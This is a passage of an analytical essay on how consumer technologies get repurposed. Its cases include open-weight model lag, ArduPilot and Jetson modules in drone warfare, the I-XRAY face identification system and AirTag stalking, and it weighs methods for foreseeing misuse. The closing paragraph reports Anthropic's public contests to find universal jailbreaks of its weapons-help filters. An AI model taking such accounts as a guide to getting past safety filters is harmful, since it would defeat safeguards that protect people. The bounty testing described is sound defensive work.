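| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
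| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

This is where the headline range of 6 to 12 months comes from. The three lower figures are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

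Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The larger lag on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, is consistent with this, though people's preferences are also a poor guide to ability. The memory calculation also assumes that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens. Their working record then takes up 15 gibibytes, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

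Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, has no newer estimate of the lag for gaming cards, but we can make a rough one. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B on 14 August 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below the 753-billion-weight GLM-5.2. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, had found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in early March. Qwen 3.8 was therefore at least five months behind the frontier when it came out. If nobody has released a better model for a single card since, the lag had grown to about nine months by early December. Both figures are approximate because Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, but they are close to the 2025 range.

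Scores like these overstate how well small models perform in practice. Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision versions, and quantising a model to four bits typically lowers its score by one to three points. Willison ran a 17-gigabyte version of Qwen 3.8 at home, and it used up a limit of 8,192 tokens on reasoning alone when given simple problems. With a higher limit, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using earlier Qwen models in a small software business. The workstation card they ran on paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised because they made things up and got stuck in endless loops, especially when quantised enough to fit a consumer card.

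Even so, old cards keep gaining abilities. *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) describes running Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model has 74 billion weights, far above the limit Epoch AI had calculated for a card with that much memory, and it produced about 90 tokens a second. The median price of a used 3090 on eBay was $1,580, slightly more than Nvidia charged for a new one six years earlier.

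### The gap between open and closed models

The lag for gaming cards differs from the gap between open and closed models, which compares the best open-weight model of any size with the best model that a company offers only through hosted access. Kimi K3.1 Pro counts towards the open-closed gap, although it is far too big for a gaming card.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, made on 3 December. Epoch AI had calculated an average for January to May. The government bodies CAISI, in the United States, and AISI, in Britain, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June.

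| Estimate | What it covers | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka measures how far an open model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag on any given day depends heavily on the timing of the latest releases, so an average over several months is a better basis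 for planning.

Epoch AI calculated such an average by repeating the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one when their scores no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average rises from four months to six. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter test, but the two estimates use different indexes and one is a snapshot, so the drop from six months to three may not mean that open models are catching up rapidly. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, which suggests that the gap has, if anything, widened slightly.

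Benchmark tuning affects this measure as well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can't easily train a model for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work. The true gap may be wider, because companies sometimes don't release their strongest models.

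A company that keeps its weights private should probably expect well-equipped outsiders to have a comparable model within three to ten months. Individuals with a gaming card may need a year or more to get the same quality in everyday work, and the published scores are a poor guide to how much longer it will take.

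## Combinations: autopilots, small AI computers and smart glasses

Most of the uses described so far needed several components. KinectFusion joined a game camera to a graphics card, and AlexNet needed labelled photographs as well as gaming cards. A combination can do things none of its parts can do alone, and often nobody assesses it in advance, because each maker tests only its own product. Makers couldn't test every combination anyway, because a hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, nearly all of them useless.

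### A hobby autopilot

ArduPilot is a free program that flies or steers a vehicle. Many times a second, it reads the vehicle's motion sensors, works out how far the vehicle has tilted or strayed from its route, and adjusts the motors to correct this. According to the ArduPilot developer site, it works on planes, helicopters, rovers and submarines, and volunteers and paid programmers contribute to it.

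Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, started ArduPilot in his basement in 2007 with other hobbyists. One of them, Jordi Muñoz, had built an autopilot for a toy helicopter using motion sensors from a Nintendo Wii controller, so ArduPilot grew partly out of repurposed gaming hardware. In Stanford eCorner's *Flying Under the Radar* (2018), Anderson explained how hobbyists had outpaced the military drone industry by taking the opposite approach. They kept prices low, accepted unreliable machines, minimised their exposure to regulation and aimed at a mass consumer market.

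ArduPilot's licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, lets anyone use the code for any purpose, including war. In their code of conduct, however, the developers pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". The pledge binds developers, who should refuse to help anyone they know is building a weapon, but not users. The project's rules for AI coding assistants contain a similar ban. When a user asked on the project's forum to what extent the ecosystem is used for military purposes, someone replied that such use was regrettable and that the team had voted some years earlier to stay out of weapons work.

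### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from cargo trucks. It used 117 drones against at least four bases, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). The planning took 18 months, and the targets were as far east as Irkutsk, almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot.

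Jason Short, another of ArduPilot's creators, wrote on X, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." He added that he had only wanted to make flying robots. Anderson wrote on LinkedIn that the software had launched from his basement 18 years earlier, and called this "crazy". Both men seem to have been more astonished than proud or sorry.

Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, asked Amanda Brock, the head of the British open-source organisation OpenUK, whether governments might now restrict software such as ArduPilot. Brock thought this would be like banning knives after a stabbing. Brock said that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had, and that lawmakers rather than licences should decide which uses are acceptable. Drones also have peaceful uses, such as carrying blood between London hospitals. The comparison with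 knives is a good argument against banning the code, but it doesn't settle what developers should do when they learn that someone asking for help is building a weapon.

The damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. Short wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, and 404 Media put the share at a third. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft and more than $7 billion in damage, according to CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos*. Outside estimates were lower. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported the US figures, The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compiled counts from satellite images and drone footage, and *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International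 Studies, counted losses base by base.

| Who counted | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| US officials | Up to 20 hit, about 10 of them destroyed |
| Analysts cited by The Insider, from satellite images | 15 destroyed |
| Analysts cited by The Insider, from drone footage | Up to 23 |
| CSIS | At least 14 damaged or destroyed at three bases, and an uncertain number at a fourth |

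Satellite images can miss light damage, so the number of aircraft hit may be somewhat higher than the outside counts. But the highest outside count, 23, is only a little over half the SBU's figure. CSIS's list includes a cargo plane and two radar planes as well as bombers.

It is hard to tell how much ArduPilot contributed to this. The operation also needed explosives, trucks and eighteen months of secrecy. ArduPilot probably saved the SBU time and money, but a state that could organise the rest could presumably have used another free autopilot, such as PX4, or written its own.

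### Redmon and the object detector

An autopilot can follow a route without recognising anything on the ground. An object detector is a program that recognises things in a picture, draws boxes around them and labels them. One of the most popular is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, introduced with colleagues in 2016. YOLO passes the whole picture through a neural network once, which is much faster than examining many patches separately, as earlier detectors typically did.

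The third version, which Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described in *YOLOv3*, divides the picture into three grids, from coarse to fine, and predicts three boxes for every cell. Each box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for how likely it is to contain an object, and 80 for how likely that object is to belong to each of 80 everyday categories, such as dogs and bicycles. A picture of 320 by 320 pixels produces 6,300 boxes, and the program keeps only the most promising. Processing a picture of that size took 22 milliseconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, fast enough for 45 pictures a second. With larger pictures, YOLOv3 took 51 milliseconds and was about as accurate, on one common measure, as a rival model that took 198 milliseconds.

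The network learns its categories from labelled pictures, so a user can train it on different pictures to find something else. Redmon and Farhadi listed counting zebras in a national park among the good uses. Their paper ended with a sarcastic passage about who else wanted such detectors, naming the military and companies that collect personal data. Redmon disclosed in a footnote that his own funding came from Google and the US Office of Naval Research.

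In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because its military applications and the privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), this came up in an argument about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun asking authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto thought specialists should predict these consequences, since doing so is difficult. Redmon called it a really bad argument that researchers needn't think about their impact because it was hard and others could do it for them. Another researcher suggested that Redmon could have stayed and used his reputation to raise awareness, and others suggested that he could have worked only on medical imaging.

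Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two co-authors published *YOLOv4* (2020), which was 10% more accurate than Redmon's last version and 12% faster. They designed it so that people could train and run it on a single ordinary graphics card. Different developers soon released a fifth version. The guide *YOLOv5*, from the computer vision company viso.ai, describes that version as seemingly faster and easier to use than the earlier ones.

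Redmon's departure therefore did little or nothing to slow the spread of object detectors. That is evidence against quitting as a way to prevent misuse, but Redmon may also just not have wanted to take part in it. He later returned to computer vision for a narrower purpose, working on models that help environmental and humanitarian groups. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) introduces a talk given at a workshop on AI and peace and invites readers to look at this work.

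### Jetson modules in Russian weapons

A detector on a drone needs a computer small enough for the drone to carry. Nvidia's Jetson Orin is a palm-sized computer with a graphics processor, made for robots, cameras and other machines that run neural networks on board. One kit costs $249, according to TechSpot. It is far too slow to fall under US limits on advanced AI chips.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use near the city of Sumy. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that most of the other parts came from China, but the image sensor came from the Japanese company Sony and a relay from an Irish firm.

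In a CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems through which an operator could have controlled them, but those it recovered in October and November had none. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

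Bondar used the Ukrainian agency's database of more than 5,350 electronic parts from Russian weapons and found 705 drone parts that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States had designed or branded 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. These figures are consistent with the V2U being mostly Chinese, because they leave out motors, batteries and other parts unrelated to AI. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI, whether or not it did.

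By August 2026, the Ukrainian agency had also found a Jetson Orin in the S-71 cruise missile. Leong (2026) notes in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* that this module is mainly intended for commercial robots and computer vision. Levytska reported in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that the agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. This caution is sensible because such a module can also do other computing, and Bondar likewise warns that finding such parts does not confirm that a weapon is autonomous.

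### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is stronger for the Molniya, a cheap drone that Russian volunteers and civilian engineers first built in garages. The state later paid to mass-produce it. According to Bondar, its designers chose civilian electronics because sanctions can't easily block them. In the standard versions, an operator chooses the target and the software only keeps the drone on course for it.

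On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence. Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and that on-board software was meant to choose the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Ukraine has also been testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

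The wreckage supports some parts of this account better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drones carried Jetson computers | Reporters photographed a module in each of two drones, and Nvidia identified the model | Very strong |
| Nobody was steering them | The drones had no antennas, and a group of about six sent no radio signals | Strong, though the radio monitoring was Ukraine's |
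| Software chose the final target | Investigators read the unencrypted code, which listed the kinds of object to attack | Fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war |
| The drone that killed the three people worked the same way | Ukrainian investigators examined its wreckage, but the newspaper's article did not show it | Plausible, with less outside evidence |

Gizmodo, which reported Nvidia's identification of the module, noted that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident.

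Even if all four claims are true, the software did not target these three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A drone can hit a wall because of faulty navigation, a badly planned route or a damaged wing, and investigators can't tell which from finding a Jetson in the debris. A human pilot might have seen the building and pulled up, but there was so little time that they might not have.

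### How the modules reached Russia

Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia, but it is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Bondar reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, direct exports of restricted electronics from Western countries fell sharply while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose, and some goods passed through other countries on the way. Ukrainian intelligence named two Russian and two Chinese companies that had helped supply or assemble the V2U's parts. This evidence establishes a likely channel, but not the route taken by the modules in Zaporizhzhia.

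Nvidia had already responded to an earlier report about a Jetson in a version of Russia's Shahed drone. According to Tyson's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the company described the modules as consumer products for students, developers and startups, not designed for military purposes. It promised to cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls. That threat gives distributors a reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter someone who buys a kit from a shop and resells it. Nvidia can't track a $249 computer through several owners the way it could monitor customers on its own servers.

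Some companies go further. Holybro, which makes drone parts, says in its *Code of Conduct* that it doesn't sell its products for use in weapons or military drones, or to buyers in Russia and several other places under embargo. Such a rule stops honest and careless buyers, but a buyer can still get around it by lying about the purpose or reselling the parts later.

### I-XRAY

Smart glasses raised the same problem in civilian life. In September 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system for identifying strangers on the street. The wearer's Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program on a computer detected the faces. PimEyes, a commercial face-search website, found other photographs of each person online. A language model then inferred the person's name from the pages where those photographs appeared. The program looked up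 the name on sites that sell or publish addresses and phone numbers, and sent the results to the wearer's phone. In a video, the students used this information to greet strangers as though they had met before.

Nguyen and Ardayfio said they wanted to warn people that this was possible. They didn't publish the code, and they wrote a guide explaining how people can remove themselves from face-search and address databases. Meta pointed out that its glasses had no face recognition, and that the students' software would work with photographs from any camera.

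Meta was right about the camera, since anyone could already photograph a stranger with a phone and upload the picture to PimEyes. The glasses made this harder to notice because they look much like ordinary ones and signal recording only with a small light. The language model made it faster by doing the reading that a person would otherwise have done. Calling every part of I-XRAY harmless on its own is therefore misleading, because face search was already a threat to privacy.

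Meta's position on face recognition has shifted. In 2021, it shut down Facebook's system for recognising people in photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion users. In October 2024, a few weeks after the I-XRAY video, it announced tests of face recognition for two narrower purposes: catching scam adverts that use celebrities' faces and helping people back into locked accounts. In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning a feature for its glasses, known internally as Name Tag, that would let wearers identify people through its AI assistant. Meta's options included limiting the feature to people the wearer was connected to on its platforms, or extending it to strangers with public accounts.

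A feature like this could greatly help blind people, who often can't tell who has come into a room. An internal document had proposed offering it first at a conference for the blind. The feature would also change who is responsible. I-XRAY used products from several companies, none of which had designed the combination. If Meta supplied the camera, the face matching and the names, it would have made the combination itself and could test it before release.

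### Responsibility for combined parts

Under a common legal test, an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works poorly for combinations. If a weapon needs five irreplaceable parts, all five makers meet the test, and each seems to have caused the whole result. If every part has a substitute, no maker meets it, even though the harm still happened.

Game theory offers a way to divide up the result, called the Shapley value. Imagine adding the available parts in a random order, and give the credit to whichever part first makes the system work. A part's share is the fraction of possible orders in which it gets the credit. Suppose a system like I-XRAY needs a face-search site, of which there is only one, and a camera from any of n equally good makers. The site completes the system unless it comes first in the order, which happens once in n + 1 times, so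 the shares are:

```
face-search site:   n / (n + 1)
each camera maker:  1 / (n × (n + 1))
```

If there is only one camera maker, it and the site get half each, but with nine makers, the site gets 90% and each maker about 1%. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real I-XRAY had more parts and PimEyes has competitors. They show why a maker's share shrinks quickly when others sell the same thing.

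The Shapley value measures how much a system depends on a part, not blame. In that calculation, a student who built I-XRAY would be just one more necessary part, even though only the student had decided to identify strangers. The value also doesn't measure how much harm a new release would add to what people can already do. To judge a maker's responsibility, it helps to consider how specific the part is to the harmful use, what the maker could know about the buyer, and whether there are substitutes.

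| Component | Substitutes | Specific to the harmful use? | What the maker can know about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Other free autopilots | No | Very little, unless they ask for help |
| YOLO | Other detectors, and versions by other developers | Not until someone trains it on military targets | Very little |
| Jetson Orin | Other small computers, often slower | No | Who the distributors are, but not later owners |
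| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Phones and other small cameras | Only in being inconspicuous | Whose account it is, and that they are streaming |
| PimEyes | A few other face-search sites | Yes, since it finds people by their faces | Whose account it is, and what they search for |

By these standards, PimEyes bears more responsibility for I-XRAY than Meta does. Its product performs the most important step, has few substitutes, and runs on PimEyes's own servers, so the company can look for suspicious search patterns. The people who assembled each system, including the drone in Zaporizhzhia, bear the most responsibility on all three counts. Someone collected pictures of targets and trained a detector on them. That detector was the most specialized part of the drone, and its developers almost certainly knew its purpose.

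The Jetson is the hardest case because its substitutes are imperfect. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech parts, and Bondar considers graphics processors the best choice for AI that has to react in real time. Cutting off Russia's supply of Jetsons might therefore make its drones slower or less accurate without grounding them. But the Jetson isn't specific to weapons, and withdrawing it would also take it away from the students and robot builders it was made for.

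A maker's knowledge can also change. Before June 2025, Nvidia may have had no particular reason to expect Jetsons in Russian drones. After the V2U analysis, it knew that some were ending up in them, though not through which buyers. It was still selling new modules, so it could check its distributors more carefully and look into unusually large orders. ArduPilot's developers learned something similar from Operation Spiderweb, but they have no orders to check. They can decline to help someone who is openly building a weapon, as they had already promised.

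## Foreseeability and the methods for improving it

Nvidia expected people to find new uses for its chips, but it did not expect neural networks to become the largest of them. A maker can foresee new uses at three levels of detail: their existence, their kind and their scale.

A maker that foresees the existence of repurposing expects only that buyers will do something it hasn't planned. One that foresees the kind can name the use, as Adafruit named robotics on the day the Kinect went on sale. One that foresees the scale also knows roughly how soon the use will come and how many people will adopt it. None of the makers described so far seems to have foreseen the scale.

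Each level of foresight helps with a different decision. A maker that foresees only that people will repurpose its component can set up a way to hear about unexpected uses and to update what it has sold. If it also foresees the kind of use, it can build a safeguard, or better tools if the use is a good one. It needs some idea of the scale of the use to decide how much effort to put into the safeguard and whether it has to be ready at launch.

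### What Apple knew about the AirTag

Foresight also depends on whom the maker asks. Apple's AirTag is a $29 disc, about the size of a quarter, that people attach to keys or luggage. Any Apple device within range of its Bluetooth signal relays the tag's location to the tag's owner. Apple (2021) put the number of devices in this network at nearly a billion when it announced the product in April, so a tag can report its position almost anywhere that people live, which makes it as useful for following a person as for finding a suitcase.

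Apple foresaw that people would use AirTags to track others without their knowledge, and it included safeguards when it launched them. An iPhone would warn its user if somebody else's AirTag was travelling with them. A tag that had been away from its owner for long enough would play a sound when it moved, and anyone who found it could tap it with a phone to get instructions for disabling it.

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American charity, had advised Apple in the past, but not on the AirTag. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals more about AirTag stalking protections as domestic abuse concerns expressed* sets out NNEDV's objections. Android users got no on-screen alert, only a sound from the tag after three days. The timer also restarted whenever the tag came near its owner's iPhone, so someone tracking a partner they lived with would reset it every evening by coming home.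 Corbin Streett of NNEDV thought Apple had been picturing a stranger on the street rather than "the person you come home to every day".

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, tested the AirTag by letting a colleague track him. MacRumors' *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report* (2021) reports that the colleague received his location every few minutes, to within about half a block. The alarm eventually sounded, with 15 seconds of light chirping.

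Apple shortened the delay less than five weeks after the AirTag went on sale, as MacRumors' *Apple Enhancing AirTags Anti-Stalking Measures With Android App and Shorter Sound Intervals* (2021) reported. Android users waited more than two years for automatic warnings about AirTags, which Google began sending in July 2023. In May 2024, Google extended the warnings to other Bluetooth trackers, using a specification it had written with Apple (Google, 2024). Streett had suggested this partnership in 2021, noting that the two companies had already worked together on COVID-19 contact tracing.

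| Complaint in spring 2021 | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three days is too long | The sound starts at a random time between 8 and 24 hours after separation | June 2021 |
| Android phones give no warning | Apple released an app that people had to open to scan for tags | December 2021 |
| | Android phones warn their users automatically | July 2023 |
| Coming home resets the timer | The automatic warnings respond to a tag's movements, not to the sound timer | July 2023 |

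Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) announced louder tones, earlier alerts and a message during setup that tracking people without their consent is a crime in many places. It also said that misuse was rare.

That claim is hard to check. Schneier's *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported* summarises records that the news site Motherboard obtained from eight US police departments. Over eight months, 150 police reports mentioned AirTags. In 50 of them, women had called because they were getting warnings about a tag that wasn't theirs, and 25 of these women strongly suspected a man they knew, such as a husband, an ex-partner or a boss. These cases fit Streett's picture of the typical stalker better than they fit the image of a stranger on the street.

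People suing Apple claim a much larger number, more than 40,000 stalking reports to the company between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 37 a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). Some may have been false alarms, since borrowing keys with a tag on them can also set off a warning. Misuse could be rare as a share of all tags sold and still affect tens of thousands of people.

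Àine O'Neill, a plaintiff in an earlier case, *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*, had moved to Los Angeles to work in film and television. In November 2022, O'Neill's phone warned of an AirTag and a sound seemed to come from under the car, but O'Neill, a roommate and a garage all failed to find the tag. O'Neill gave up a television role and moved back to Ireland. In another plaintiff's family, a daughter saw a warning but didn't mention it because she didn't know what it meant. The judge, Chhabria (2024), had to treat these accounts as true at that stage of the case. If they are true, Apple's alert worked as designed in both cases but gave the victims little protection.

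Chhabria also wrote that it was "obvious" from the beginning that the AirTag would be especially useful to stalkers. The details were obvious to fewer people. People who work with victims would have thought immediately of an abuser who comes home every night, but Apple's engineers may not have. In *Problem Statement* (Olsen), a talk to engineers writing a common standard for trackers, an NNEDV director explained that abusers were tracking people's locations long before Bluetooth tags existed. Eva Galperin of the EFF, quoted in Fortune (2022), doubted that Apple would have made the same choices after consulting "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse". According to the lawsuits, Apple later acknowledged in its own documents that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before shipping.

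Asking them would not have solved every problem. Apple could have shortened the timer before launch, since it did so weeks later, but automatic alerts on Android required Google's help. The same documents described the safeguards as able to "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use. eBay sellers were soon offering AirTags with the speaker removed.

### Famous cases and forgotten warnings

Fortune called the stalking "entirely predictable", which is fair, because the warnings were on record around the time of the launch. But people tend to find any outcome predictable once they know it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings and asked them how likely each had been on the evidence available beforehand. People rated an ending as more likely if they had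 been told it was the true one.

Lists of famous cases add another distortion, because they leave out most of what happened:

| | A major unplanned use followed | None followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had predicted it | AirTags and stalking | The alarm in 2000 that PlayStation 2 consoles might guide missiles |
| Nobody had | Graphics cards and Bitcoin | Nearly all other products |

The famous cases are all in the middle column. Someone who studies only those will conclude that repurposing is common and that makers should heed every warning. We can't tell how often warnings come true without also counting the ones that came to nothing, which people soon forget, just as they forget failed predictions of good uses. We also can't tell how common repurposing is without counting the webcams, toys and kitchen scales that buyers used as the maker intended, and hardly anybody writes about those.

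An invented example shows why the missing cases matter. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 new products lead to serious harm through a use the maker didn't plan, and a company's screening method catches 80% of the harmful products but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to serious harm | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Doesn't | about 100 | about 895 | 995 |

The method sounds accurate, but only about 4% of the products it flags are harmful. A company that cancelled every flagged product would lose about 25 harmless ones for each harmful one, along with any good uses buyers might have found for them.

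A flag is better treated as a reason to look more closely. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged products, would leave about 3 harmful and 10 harmless products flagged, so nearly one flag in four would now be correct. The company would also miss about two of every five harmful products, instead of one. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the same people do both.

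The base rate, here 5 in 1,000, depends on which products the company compares its own with. Very few consumer gadgets lead to serious harm. But some buyers of cheap, easily hidden trackers are practically certain to use them for stalking, because people used earlier trackers that way. To foresee this, Apple needed to compare the AirTag with other trackers and ask people who knew what had happened with those, which doesn't require an unusually good screening method.

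### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is a method from computer security in which a team lists who might abuse a product, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts it for AI developers and extends it to beneficial uses. The team starts from the intended use and adds other beneficial ones by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at how people use competitors' products. For misuses, it works through published catalogues of known attacks and records whether each misuse attacks the system or uses the system to attack somebody else. It then decides which uses to forbid, control or assess further.

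For the AirTag, one entry might have described a person who lives with the victim, hides a tag in the victim's car and comes home every night. The iPhone alert worked only if the victim had an iPhone, and the tag made a sound only after three days away from its owner, which would never happen in this case. If somebody had thought to write this entry, the team would have found the gap in a few minutes by checking each safeguard against it.

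The uses a team foresees depend on who takes part in the exercise. Barrett and colleagues suggest including staff from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics, along with security specialists to identify misuses and marketing and sales staff to identify good uses. They mention outside stakeholders only as possible additions. This seems too weak for a consumer product, as the people who spotted the AirTag's flaws worked for charities and newspapers. Barrett and colleagues do recommend giving outsiders a way to report concerns, and repeating the exercise at major milestones or at least once a year.

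Threat modelling requires few resources and is one of the few methods that can work before a product exists. Its main weakness is that it lists only the possibilities participants think of, and the length of the list is a poor guide to how many are missing. It also doesn't estimate how likely each possibility is, so a long list can leave a team with too many false alarms, as the screening method above does.

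*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that safety tests for chatbots can show that a particular error is present but can't prove that there are no others, and that some effects of a release may not appear for years. The paper therefore defines safety partly as the ability of developers and users to adapt to new threats. This is a sensible approach when the maker expects a surprise but can't say what it will be.

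### Watching expert hobbyists

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, proposed in 1986 that companies look for new products among "lead users", people who have a need months or years before most of the market does. Lead users would gain so much from meeting the need that they often build something themselves. A company first identifies a trend, such as falling prices for depth cameras. Then it finds the people furthest ahead on that trend, often by asking experts who knows more than they do, and studies what those people have built. Finally, it checks whether ordinary customers want the same thing.

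In 1988 Urban and von Hippel tried the lead-user method with software for designing circuit boards. They invited a few lead users to a workshop to design a better system, then surveyed a larger group of users. About four in five preferred the workshop's design to the alternatives, including the best system on the market. A later study at the manufacturer 3M compared 5 product ideas from lead-user projects with 42 from its usual methods. 3M's own staff forecast that the lead-user ideas would average $146 million in annual sales by their fifth year, compared with $18 million for the others.

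Lead users were easy to find in several of the cases described earlier. Some robotics laboratories were buying expensive depth cameras before the Kinect came out, and Nvidia hired a lead user, Ian Buck.

Workshops work less well for foreseeing harmful uses, because people planning crimes are unlikely to attend. A maker can instead ask people who deal with the consequences of misuse. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) knew what abusers had done with earlier, clumsier trackers, so it could describe how they would use a better one. The maker of an AI model that writes convincing emails might ask a bank's fraud department.

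Even for beneficial uses, studying lead users mostly helps predict what kinds of use will emerge and is less helpful for predicting how widespread they will become. Lead users are unusual by definition, and a hobbyist who spends every weekend soldering will tolerate difficulties that would stop nearly everyone else. In 2005, a researcher studying people who trained neural networks on graphics cards would have correctly identified the use but had little reason to expect it to overtake gaming.

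### Outside testing and bounties

Fowler's experiment required two people and one AirTag, and Apple could have run it before launch. Outsiders are useful testers because they don't share the designers' idea of a normal user and wouldn't have to delay the product themselves if they found a problem.

A company that offers a bounty pays people for what they find instead of for their time. Most bounties cover security flaws, but they can cover other kinds of harm too. In 2021 Twitter published the program it had used to crop photographs and offered prizes to people who found harms in it. Twitter's own researchers had already studied bias by race and gender. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the program favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned, and another entrant found that it favoured English text over Arabic.

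Anthropic ran two contests to test filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. It offered up to $15,000 in the first contest and $20,000 in the second for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the filters on every forbidden question. In the first contest, 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In February 2025, the company opened a newer version of the filters to public testing. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The larger group may have succeeded because it was more varied, but the filters also differed between the contests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

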